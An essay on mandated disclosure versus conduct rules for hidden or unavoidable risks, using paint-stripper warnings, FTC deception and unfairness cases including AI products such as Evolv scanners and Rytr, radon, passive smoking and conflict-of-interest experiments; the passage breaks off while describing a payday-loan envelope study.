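# Can disclosure rules govern risks that users cannot perceive or avoid?

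## What disclosure rules are and how they are meant to work

Governments can reduce the danger of a product by making the seller tell people about it or by setting limits on the product itself. Regulators in the United States tried both on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent whose vapour can kill. Federal law requires sellers of hazardous household goods to print warnings on the label, and a shop could stock the solvent as long as the tin carried the warning. In March 2018 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) advised makers of paint stripper on how to word theirs, and the front panel recommended in CPSC's *Methylene Chloride and Paint Strippers Health and Safety Recommendations for Consumers* includes the line "INHALATION OF VAPOR CAN KILL YOU". A year later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the sale of such strippers to consumers, whatever the label said,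 in *Methylene Chloride; Regulation of Paint and Coating Removal for Consumer Use* (2019).

Neither CPSC nor EPA expected much of the paint stripper label by itself. CPSC staff, drafting the new guidance in *Update to Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy* (2018), wrote that a warning works only if it persuades people to change what they do, and that many people ignore warnings when following them is even slightly inconvenient. Following this one was considerably inconvenient, because a bathroom fan or an open window does not clear enough of the vapour. EPA counted 49 deaths among consumers and workers between 1976 and 2016. It estimated that consumer paint stripping exposed 1.3 million users and bystanders a year, including children in the house. EPA accepted that better labels would protect some users, but found that the remaining risk would still be unreasonable.

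The labelling requirement is a disclosure rule, a law that requires a firm to state or report information without setting how its product must perform. The ban is a conduct rule, a law that sets what a firm or product may or must do. Safety standards and approval requirements are also conduct rules. One regulation can contain both kinds. EPA's ban, for example, requires manufacturers to add a sentence about the prohibition to the safety data sheets sent with the solvent.

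Disclosure rules vary a good deal in what they require. In *Full Disclosure*, the standard study of the subject, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) distinguish warnings, which give readers an instruction, from what they call targeted transparency, which gives readers standardised facts and leaves the judgement to them. They exclude from targeted transparency any reports that only a government agency sees. Rules requiring such reports are still disclosure rules, because they make the firm disclose information but otherwise let it carry on as before.

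A duty to disclose also differs from a ban on false statements. A tin of paint stripper without its required warning is a "misbranded hazardous substance" under federal law, even if every word on it is true. The law against fraud or deceptive advertising mostly lets a firm stay silent, unless silence would make something it has said misleading. Disclosure rules depend on such bans, because a duty to report does little good if firms can report falsehoods. American companies that misstate their finances face civil and criminal penalties, but when Fung and colleagues wrote, nobody systematically audited the figures that factories reported on their toxic releases.

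### Why legislatures like disclosure

The classic case for disclosure comes from Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis (1913) attacked the commissions that investment banks took for selling shares and bonds. A congressional committee had proposed to forbid some of the contracts behind these commissions and to put railway securities under a federal regulator. Brandeis thought it more promising to make banks print their commission in every circular, prospectus and advertisement. He expected investors to refuse to buy when they saw an excessive charge, so that charges would settle at a reasonable level without an official setting them. He had some evidence for this. Earlier that year, the London public had bought only about a tenth of nine loan issues worth some $136 million, and a newspaper attributed this to resentment of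 underwriters' fees.

Brandeis's chapter is the source of the line "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants", which people still quote in favour of almost any disclosure law. They less often quote the limits he set. He wrote that the law should not fix bankers' profits or stop investors from making bad bargains. The disclosure also had to be "real", which meant that it was printed in large type, reached the investor directly, and could not be waived. He considered a statement filed with officials almost useless, and blamed the failure of an earlier British law partly on that defect.

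Later defenders built on the same respect for the buyer's decision. Beales (2008), in *Consumer Protection and Behavioral Economics*, calls respect for consumer choice the foundation of consumer protection policy. *Informing America* argues for information over conventional regulation on grounds of liberty, efficiency and democracy. Economists add another reason, which *Full Disclosure* illustrates with used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound but the buyer does not, so buyers offer less for every car. Owners of good cars then keep them, and the market fills with bad ones. Requiring sellers to reveal quality could repair that market without setting a minimum standard of quality.

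That last feature matters to a legislature short of time or expertise. To ban one use of one solvent, EPA had to assess the risk, find it unreasonable, examine substitutes and estimate the effect on small firms. It estimated that the ban would cost between $3.8 million and $13.7 million a year and bring $3.5 million in benefits, not counting non-fatal harm to the nervous system, which it could not price. EPA finished the risk assessment more than five years before consumer sales ended in November 2019. The new warning took about twenty months from petition to publication, but this comparison overstates how much faster a warning is, because CPSC was amending a labelling policy that had existed since 1987. Disclosure also suits risks on which communities reasonably differ. A town may accept more pollution from a factory than its neighbour would, because it wants the jobs.

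Disclosure rules save money mainly for the state. Firms may have to set up systems to measure things they never measured before, and somebody still has to check the reports.

Firms still often prefer disclosure to other kinds of rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, that disclosure does not work at all, but they grant that it appeals to people of every ideology and that corporations would rather disclose than face other regulation. In the solvent case, an industry group asked for the stronger warning six months before EPA proposed its ban. Disclosure rules can also pass when few other rules can. Three Federal Trade Commission researchers, Beales, Craswell and Salop, wrote *Information Remedies for Consumer Protection* while Congress, the courts and business were attacking consumer regulation. The federal government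 adopted 133 targeted transparency policies between 1996 and 2005, according to a count in *Full Disclosure* cited in The American Prospect's review of it.

### From report to safer conduct

A disclosure rule can improve safety only indirectly, because it does not require anyone to be safer. Fung and colleagues call this process an "action cycle". The law requires a firm to publish information. Users take it in and change their view of the product. They then act differently, for example by buying something else or putting pressure on the firm. The firm notices, works out why, and changes its product or practice. Users then base their next choices on the changed product.

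American ratings of cars' rollover risk illustrate how disclosure rules are meant to work. According to *Governance by Transparency*, the book's opening chapter, buyers were meant to see a simple five-star score and choose safer cars. Falling sales of the most top-heavy vehicles would then push manufacturers to redesign them, and fewer people would die.

The cycle can continue without achieving the rule's aim. For example, shoppers might read the nutrition label on a packet of biscuits and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat. In the book's terms, the label has had effects, because behaviour changed, but it has not been effective, because the aim was to reduce heart disease. If shoppers read the label and still buy by taste and price, it has had no effects either.

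For the cycle to work, the firm must know the risk and report it truthfully. Someone must receive the report and understand it. That person must have a reason to act and the power to do so. The firm must then change its conduct in response.

Each of them can fail on its own:

- **Truthful report.** Some factories showed sudden falls in toxic releases because they had changed their method of estimating, with no matching fall in pollution. The rollover ratings avoid this problem, since a government agency tests the cars and publishes the scores itself. Most disclosure rules rely on the firm's own data.
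- **Understanding.** CPSC staff worried that a reader would take "adequate ventilation" to mean an open window.
- **Power to act.** Since 1983 American workers have had a right to information about hazardous chemicals at work. *Full Disclosure* reports little impact, in part because workers find it daunting to change jobs or to talk a manager into using a different chemical.
- **Response.** A carmaker can answer a poor rollover score only if a safer design is feasible.

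Disclosure works only if all four conditions hold, so it can often fail even when each condition usually holds. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about two cases out of five.

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguishes disclosures that help consumers choose better among existing products from disclosures that improve the products by strengthening sellers' incentives. Someone who reads the solvent label and works outdoors is safer even though the manufacturer has changed nothing. The first three conditions may therefore be enough for people who can avoid the hazard. People who cannot avoid it also need the last condition, because their risk of harm decreases only if the firm behaves differently.

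### The argument against relying on disclosure alone

A recipient is whoever the law intends a disclosure to inform, whether a user, an investor, a neighbour, a journalist, a court or a regulator. With that term in hand, the case against disclosure as a sufficient control on hidden or inescapable risks runs as follows:

1. Disclosure reduces harm only through a recipient who acts on it.
2. People exposed to a risk that they cannot perceive or avoid cannot be that recipient, or cannot act once someone has told them.
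3. No other recipient acts reliably in their place.
4. So disclosure alone cannot govern such risks.

The opening premise nearly restates the action cycle, but it has an exception. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution before the press or the public had reacted to the figures. Companies that did so for fear of the reaction still fit the premise, because they were responding to what recipients might do. The exception would be a company that cut its pollution because it had never added up its emissions before and disliked the total. How often that happens is an empirical question, and it would be rash to base a policy on it.

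The claim about exposed people is stronger for risks they cannot avoid than for risks they cannot perceive. Labels exist to reveal hidden risks. A buyer who cannot judge the danger of a vapour can read on the label that it kills, but a child in the next room does not see the label. Even defenders of transparency make an exception for such cases. In *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of *Full Disclosure*, they observe that Congress could have put labels on leaded petrol and let drivers choose, but banned the fuel because labels would have left children in some places breathing more lead than children in others.

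Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, that nobody else acts reliably on behalf of the people exposed. Reasoning about labels cannot settle this, because it is a claim about how institutions behave. Many parties could act on disclosed information. Investors can sell, neighbours can organise, newspapers can rank the worst offenders, and regulators can learn where to look. Weil and colleagues give such third parties a central part in cases where disclosure depends on a collective response, as with pollution, but add that their agendas may not always match the interests of the people they claim to represent. A critic of disclosure has to rule out all of these parties in each field, since the defender's case needs only one that acts dependably.

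AI has made the question pressing again. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define them by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, from Stanford Law School, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as the companies covered by the disclosure law California passed in 2025, and expresses doubt that the law is enough. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all issued early frameworks by 2024.

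The main scholarly proposal for reporting by these companies gives ordinary users almost no role. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose sending information on risks to government bodies, to other developers that also report, and to independent experts. The proposal puts officials first, whereas Brandeis thought filing with them was nearly worthless. The government bodies would need technical competence, legal authority, independence and the ability to keep secrets, and Kolt and colleagues concede that governments have not yet developed that combination.

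An official who can order a developer to change course after reading an alarming report is applying a conduct rule, with the disclosure as evidence. Without that power, the official can only ask questions and hope that the developer responds. Kolt and colleagues would argue that outside scrutiny pushes careless developers towards better practice, and that regulators cannot write sensible standards for a technology they cannot see. The point about standards is hard to deny, but it supports disclosure as preparation for conduct rules, and only the point about scrutiny supports disclosure as a substitute for them.

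## Risks that people cannot perceive or avoid

People can act on disclosures about some kinds of risk but not others. A shopper with a peanut allergy cannot see traces of peanut in a biscuit, but she can read the ingredients and put the packet back. A household that knows its water contains lead may have no other supplier. A waiter in a smoky bar breathes smoke from cigarettes that other people bought. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and the resulting flight cancellations stranded passengers who had never heard of the company.

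Disclosure does something different for each of these risks. A shopper with a peanut allergy can avoid a hidden peanut once she knows about it, so an ingredient list solves her problem even if the manufacturer never changes the recipe. The household already knows about the lead, so another notice gives it no new choice, though it may help with a complaint. The waiter who breathes customers' smoke is a third party, a person harmed by a product who neither bought nor used it, and the warning on the packet is addressed to the smoker.

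The CrowdStrike failure illustrates systemic risk, the risk that one firm's failure spreads through a whole system and harms people who have no dealings with that firm. (The collapse of a large bank is the usual example.) The stranded passengers were third parties, like people who live with smokers, but systemic harm is harder to estimate. Doctors can estimate the harm from cigarette smoke by studying people who live with smokers. The harm from a bad update depends on how many airlines and hospitals use the same supplier and on what else depends on those airlines and hospitals. The supplier may not know this either, in which case it cannot report the risk.

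The categories overlap. Paint stripper vapour is a hidden risk to the person using it and a third-party risk to a child in the next room. Whether people can avoid a risk also often depends on money, since a household with lead in its water can buy a filter only if it can afford one.

### Qualities that buyers cannot check

Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they must use to judge. The style of a dress can be judged before purchase, but the taste of tinned tuna cannot. Someone who dislikes the tuna buys another brand next time, which gives the canner a reason to maintain its quality even if no law requires him to describe it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, takes this incentive into account. In its policy statement on deception,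 the FTC (1983) said it would consider carefully before suing over an inexpensive, frequently bought product that consumers can easily evaluate, because sellers who want repeat business have little reason to lie about it.

Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the category of credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). These are products whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

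Safety is often a credence quality, meaning that buyers cannot judge it even after using the product. If a solvent raises the risk of cancer twenty years later, its users notice nothing at the time, and those who develop cancer cannot tell what caused it. Buyers cannot learn about such a risk from repeat purchases, so this is where they need disclosure most. But they cannot check the seller's statements either, so disclosure is also least reliable in these markets unless someone else verifies it.

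Errors in software that claims to detect AI-written text can be hard to perceive or avoid. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC's investigation found 53% accuracy, which the law firm Benesch describes as essentially a coin flip. Workado had also told customers that it developed the tool on a broad range of material, including blog posts, when the underlying model was built mainly to classify academic writing (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). A teacher who runs an essay through such a detector may never find out whether the verdict was right. The student, who did not choose the software, is the person most likely to suffer from a wrong verdict.

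### Why an informed buyer may still buy

Suppose a product saves its buyer $10 but causes expected harm of $4 to her and $30 to strangers, where expected harm means the size of each possible injury multiplied by its probability. The law requires the seller to print both harm figures on the box, and the buyer reads them, believes them and cares only about her own interests. She buys the product because it leaves her $6 better off, even though it leaves her and the strangers $24 worse off in total.

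If her own expected harm is $12, she would lose $2 by buying and leaves the product on the shelf.

| | Own expected harm of $4 | Own expected harm of $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to the buyer | $10 | $10 |
| Buyer's net gain from buying | $6 | −$2 |
| Informed buyer's decision | Buys | Does not buy |
| Harm to strangers if she buys | $30 | $30 |
| Net result for everyone if she buys | −$24 | −$32 |

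The disclosure saves the strangers from $30 of harm in the $12 case, but only by coincidence. The buyer would make the same decision whether their harm were $3 or $3 million.

The coincidence is also unstable, because the seller can respond. Suppose that, in the $12 case, a redesign that adds $5 to the price would remove all the harm. The buyer would then gain $5 and would buy the safer product, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But suppose that a cheaper redesign, adding $1, removes the buyer's harm and leaves the strangers' harm unchanged. She would gain $9 from that version, so she would prefer it. The product would be back on sale, the information on the box would be true, and strangers would again bear $30 of expected harm.

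Real buyers are not this selfish. In the original case, the buyer stands to gain $6 from a product that does $30 of harm to strangers, so she would refuse it if she counted each dollar of their harm as more than 20 cents of harm to herself. Many people would probably give that much weight to harm to a neighbour they know. It is less clear that they would for people they will never meet, especially if each purchase adds only a little to a harm with many causes. The strangers might also act for themselves, through the press or the courts, but only if the disclosure reaches them or somebody willing to act for them.

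### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal consumer protection statute, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Unfairness and deception have separate tests.

Deception has three elements, as FTC set them out in 1983:

1. The firm makes a claim, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the firm aims its sales at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond.
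3. The claim or omission is material, which means that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it. FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it generally treats claims about safety the same way.

To establish deception, the FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled, but it has noted that an omission may be lawful even if the missing information would have helped consumers. The FTC treats consumers as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, so this definition of injury does not cover a person who had no choice to make.

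Unfairness also has three elements, and the FTC must establish all of them. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must not be able to reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. FTC (1980) set out this test in a letter to two senators, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1994. The test is so demanding because of experience with an older version, which also asked whether a practice offended public policy or was unethical. An FTC official recalled in 2003 that the agency had used its unfairness power in the 1970s to legislate against whatever it thought violated public policy, which alarmed Congress. In the 1990s the agency hardly used the power.

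A small harm to many people can count as substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. When the FTC weighs benefits, it also considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

A harm is reasonably avoidable if consumers could have escaped it by making an informed choice. The word "reasonably" matters for credence goods. In its 1980 letter, the FTC observed that consumers could in some sense avoid any injury by hiring experts to test every product before buying it, but that this would usually be too expensive. A hidden risk can therefore be legally unavoidable even if a laboratory could have found it. A clear warning may make the same risk avoidable, at least for the buyer.

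The deception test governs what firms say, so a firm can usually satisfy it by changing its words without changing its product. In July 2026, for example, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems towards goals their users would not expect. DiResta explains that such a company could reduce its legal risk by disclosing the goals clearly, outside the small print, and the system could then keep pursuing them. In the same statement, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides some state rules on company conduct, such as Colorado's AI act, where they conflict with it, because in its view these rules push companies to alter what their models produce.

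The unfairness test governs what firms do. In the 1980s the FTC used it to make a rule against certain terms in consumer loans, including clauses that let a lender collect a borrower's wages from the employer without first going to court. A borrower who needed the loan could read such a clause and still be unable to avoid it. Opponents argued that the FTC had no power to intervene unless lenders had used deceit or coercion or had hidden something important. The D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule.

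Rules against unfair practices can require sellers to warn users, as well as to behave differently. A complaint in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* concerned the Gut Buster, an exercise device whose spring could snap and injure the user. The FTC charged that the sellers' failure to disclose this risk was an unfair practice.

Cox Media Group and two smaller firms advertised an AI service that supposedly listened to conversations through people's devices and used them to target advertisements. The firms were actually reselling email lists bought from data brokers. The FTC announced in May 2026 that they had agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over these claims, and it made the orders final in August (FTC, 2026). The agency also said that the service would have broken the law even if it had worked as advertised, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive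 Ad Targeting Claims* (2026).

### The scanner and the stabbed student

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through security scanners, and more than 800 American schools were using them when the FTC took action against the company in November 2024. Evolv had advertised that its AI would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and that schools could cut their labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the FTC, the scanners sometimes missed weapons and flagged laptops and water bottles. In October 2022 one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials turned up the sensitivity, which produced a false alarm rate of 50%.

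The FTC had a strong deception case. The claims concerned the main purpose of the product, and a school could hardly be expected to test them by carrying knives through the scanners. Evolv had also pointed to a report by a "fully independent" third party. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and remove negative findings from the report. Both counts were for deception. The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv did not have to return money already paid. Ferguson thought that even the right to cancel was at the very edge of the FTC's authority, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the provision the FTC was using allowed only orders about ongoing or future conduct.

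An unfairness case would have been harder for the FTC to make. A missed knife can cause substantial injury, and a school that believed the advertising had little chance of avoiding it. But the FTC would have had to weigh that injury against the scanners' benefits, and a scanner that misses some knives may still be better than no scanner. If Evolv had disclosed the scanners' failures, it would also have been harder to argue that schools could not avoid the risk.

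The deception test depended on whether Evolv was likely to mislead the school that bought the scanner, not on what the stabbed student believed. The settlement gave the student nothing. Still, honest advertising might have helped before the attack, because a school that knew about the missed knives could have kept its metal detectors. That protection depends on how much the buyer cares about safety. Schools are responsible for their pupils' safety and have reason to care about a missed knife, whereas a stadium owner might care more about short queues.

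The unfairness test can, in principle, cover the student. The statute refers to injury to consumers and does not require that they bought the product or relied on a claim. In its 1980 letter, the FTC gave an example of an unwarranted safety risk: a company had handed out free razor blades in a way that could let small children get hold of them. Those children would not have bought anything or relied on an advertisement. The example is not conclusive, because the company settled and no court ruled on the point. The FTC also cautioned that it might leave health and safety to other agencies, and it had already turned down a request to require fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants partly for that reason. Even a successful unfairness case would not give the student a right to sue, since only the government can enforce the FTC Act.

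For now, the FTC shows little interest in testing how far its authority over unfair practices extends to AI. DiResta describes a "dual approach" since 2025, in which the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but continued to pursue false claims about them. Many of the false-claims cases concern promises of easy money. FBA Machine sold online shops supposedly run by AI, and the FTC said it defrauded customers of more than $15 million. Its owner accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities, so a deception case can end in a restriction on conduct. Air AI, which made similar promises to small businesses, accepted an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that its operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

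The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has brought cases of the same type. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit over a trading platform whose AI signals never existed. The SEC alleges that the platform's operators impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. In October, Prentice (2026) reported in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* that the agency is also examining AI companies' disclosures because investors fear a bubble. These cases protect people who hand over money because of what somebody told them, but a bystander has not done that.

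### Radon, passive smoking and AI-assisted attacks

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses. Nobody can see or smell it, and EPA estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. A homeowner can buy a cheap test and install a fan if the reading is high, so for them radon is like the peanut in the biscuit, a risk they can avoid once they know about it. For a tenant who needs the landlord's permission to install anything, it is closer to the lead in the water. A child depends on somebody else whether the home is owned or rented, so one person in a house may be able to avoid the risk while another cannot.

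Radon also has no manufacturer who could make it safer, so disclosure laws have to apply to whoever sells or rents out the house. Many American states require sellers to disclose any known radon results. This gives sellers some reason not to test, since they cannot be made to disclose a result they don't have. Requiring a test before each sale would remove this incentive.

Passive smoking is a risk to third parties, and for a long time it was also a hidden one. People could smell the smoke, but the US Surgeon General did not conclude until 1986 that it causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. After that finding was published, waiters could learn of the danger, but they could not escape smoke at work without finding another job. Warnings to smokers can still help waiters, as in the $12 case, if they persuade smokers to quit for the sake of their own lungs. Filters, the industry's remedy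 for smokers' fears, had the same defect as the $1 redesign. A filter sits between the tobacco and the smoker's mouth, so it does nothing about smoke from the burning end.

Warnings can also appeal to smokers' concern for other people. In 2009 Congress drafted a cigarette-packet warning that tobacco smoke can harm the smoker's children. Most parents would easily pass the 20-cent test for their own child, but the waiter's customers may not care as much about him. Bans on smoking in bars protect him regardless of how much they care.

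An AI model that helps its user attack someone else is a harder case for disclosure than either of these. Cigarette smoke is a by-product the smoker would happily do without, but an attacker wants the harm, or wants money he can get only by causing it. Telling him how dangerous the model is may make it more attractive to him. Warning possible victims is more useful if they can defend themselves, for instance by repairing a flaw in their software, but most people cannot tell who might attack them or with which model. Disclosure is more useful to those who can restrain the user or the developer.

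American consumer law has already dealt with a mild version of this problem. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In 2024 the FTC charged that the tool gave its users the means to deceive shoppers and that offering it was unfair. Rytr accepted an order banning it from selling any service for generating reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the agency withdrew the ban in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

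The FTC recognised three situations in which a supplier can be held responsible for its customers' deception: the supplier wrote the deceptive material itself, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the product to break the law. It found none of these in the complaint, which did not allege that anyone had published the reviews. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint had not shown a likely injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. The obstacle was the lack of evidence of harm and of what the company knew, not the shoppers' lack of a relationship with Rytr. Published tests showing that a model can write convincing scam messages would provide only part of that evidence, because they show what the model can do but not what a particular customer intends. The developer's account records might show that intent, but companies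 do not normally publish them.

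## Whether telling users changes what they do

Disclosure is most likely to work when the person who receives the information is also the one at risk. A borrower considering an expensive loan has good reason to act on a clear statement of its cost, and so does a diner who sees a bad hygiene grade in a restaurant window. If disclosure seldom changes what these people do, it is unlikely to offer much protection to people whose safety depends on someone else's choice.

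Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that disclosure seldom changes what users do. They searched the statutes of three American states, found several hundred disclosure mandates, and reviewed studies of how such mandates work in fields from home loans to the warnings that police read to suspects. They accept that information can help people decide, but deny that a legislature can reliably improve unfamiliar and complicated decisions by ordering one party to give the other a standard set of facts.

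### Why Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect mandates to fail

Their explanation starts with legislators, who can easily meet the demand for action after a scandal by passing a disclosure rule. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state their interest rates in a standard form, passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. When a mandate disappoints, legislators tend to conclude that it left something out, so mandates grow and rarely shrink. Meanwhile, legislators can put off the harder question of whether to ban some kinds of loan.

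Even willing firms and institutions struggle to carry out a disclosure mandate. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish statistics on campus crime. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and an expert who audits their reports said she had never found a campus that fully complied. A college that encourages students to report crimes also looks more dangerous than one that doesn't. Firms that don't want to disclose can comply badly. European law requires medicine leaflets to list every known adverse effect in terms a patient can understand, but 40% of the leaflets in a British study didn't indicate how likely any of them was.

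People also receive far more information than they can read. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, distinguishes overload, where one notice contains too much, from accumulation, where a person gets too many notices. A regulator can reduce overload but has little control over accumulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tested new mortgage forms and produced a much better one, but borrowers received it in a stack of at least 50 forms because other statutes require the rest. Ben-Shahar compares public attention to a common pasture, since each new notice leaves less of it for the others.

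Many people could not use the information even if they had time to read it. More than 40 million American adults were functionally illiterate, according to a 1999 medical report that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite. People have even more trouble with numbers. Researchers asked women of above-average literacy three questions, such as what 1% of 1,000 is. 16% answered all three correctly, and 30% got none right. Replacing numbers with words does not solve the problem. European guidelines use "common" for a side effect that occurs in 1% to 10% of patients, but patients took the word to mean about 45%.

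Explaining disclosures more thoroughly helps less than one might hope. In another study, researchers mailed patients an explanation of how their health plans paid doctors, then phoned to quiz them and repeat the main points. Most patients still answered no more than half of the questions correctly.

Much of this evidence measures understanding, but people can choose well without understanding much. A patient who forgets the risks of an operation may still have been right to have it. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of the professors' later book, notes that they judge disclosure by whether it leads to careful, well-informed decisions, when a notice might instead work by provoking a quick reaction. Bubb would evaluate each kind of notice separately rather than presume against them all.

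Studies of behaviour are therefore a better test. Some American states required doctors to give breast cancer patients special information about alternatives to removing the whole breast. Use of less drastic surgery rose by 6% to 13%, but the increase lasted only 3 to 12 months.

### Who opens a software licence

Economists argue that buyers who read contracts can protect the majority who don't. If a seller cannot tell the two groups apart, and enough careful buyers refuse bad terms, the seller has to offer everybody good terms. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied this "informed minority" argument to contracts in 1979, and gave an example in which a third of buyers were enough. The same reasoning could justify a safety disclosure that most people ignore.

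Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, checked whether such a minority exists among people who buy software online. They tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and recorded who opened the licence agreement. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand did, and most of them read only a small part. In an earlier version of the study, Bakos and colleagues (2009) estimated that a seller would do better to lose all these readers than to offer just one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support. That would probably still be true if readers were ten times as common.

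Shoppers may have had little to gain by reading the licences. They were more likely to open those of small companies and of firms offering somewhat suspicious products such as freeware, which suggests that they trusted larger companies' reputations. Licences are also an imperfect proxy for safety warnings. A critic of Ben-Shahar and Schneider notes in The Regulatory Review that company lawyers write much of the licence text to protect the firm, and that no law requires them to include it.

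Even so, the result casts doubt on relying on an informed minority to make hidden hazards safer. Reputation is a weak check on sellers of credence goods, so attentive readers would matter more in those markets.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

A notice that people do read can still leave them worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that experts may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more the closer they came. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, while advisers could examine it closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

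Advisers helped estimators guess how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of the conflicted groups, a note in large bold type below the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict kept hidden | Conflict disclosed |
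|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between the advice and their guesses widened by less than $2.50. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt freer to mislead people who had received a warning, and because they wanted to cancel out the discount they expected. Estimators could not easily correct for this, since a suggested number tends to pull people's guesses towards it even when they know it is unreliable.

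The coin experiment is awkward to interpret because people generally underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so the inflated advice brought the disclosure group's average guess almost exactly to the true value. Individual guesses were still further off, some too high and others too low. The fall in estimators' earnings also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, who estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. This time participants had detailed information about each property, and each adviser worked with the same estimator for all four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice significantly,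 but Cain reports that the effect on earnings was similar to that in the coin experiment.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when recipients can punish bad advice, or when professional norms are strong. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one experiment, an investor only had to choose the punishment option, and the system automatically penalised every bad adviser. Patients rarely have proof of bad advice, because a doctor may sincerely believe in a drug whose maker pays him, and nobody can easily show that the payment affected his advice.

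This reply is persuasive about doctors, but it also identifies when disclosure can work. Someone has to be able to check the advice and penalise a bad adviser, and a regulator with inspectors can do that better than a patient can.

The results apply less clearly to manufacturers, who seldom give personal advice. But the law may give them a similar licence. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review complains that warnings can protect American firms from liability for defective products. That protection would give a firm a financial reason to add a warning instead of fixing the defect.

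### Redesigned payday loan envelopes

The best experimental evidence in favour of disclosure comes from payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. Lenders charge about $15 to $17 per $100, or more than 400% a year. The law already required them to disclose the annual rate, but many borrowers in a survey said it was 15%, apparently confusing it with the fee.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, persuaded a national payday lending chain to change the cash envelopes at 77 stores in eleven states. They randomly assigned the envelopes by store and day for two weeks. One version compared the loan's annual rate with the rates on credit cards, car loans and mortgages. Another showed how fees add up, with $300 borrowed for three months costing $270 from a payday lender and $15 on a credit card. The third showed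 how many times people typically renew a loan before repaying it.

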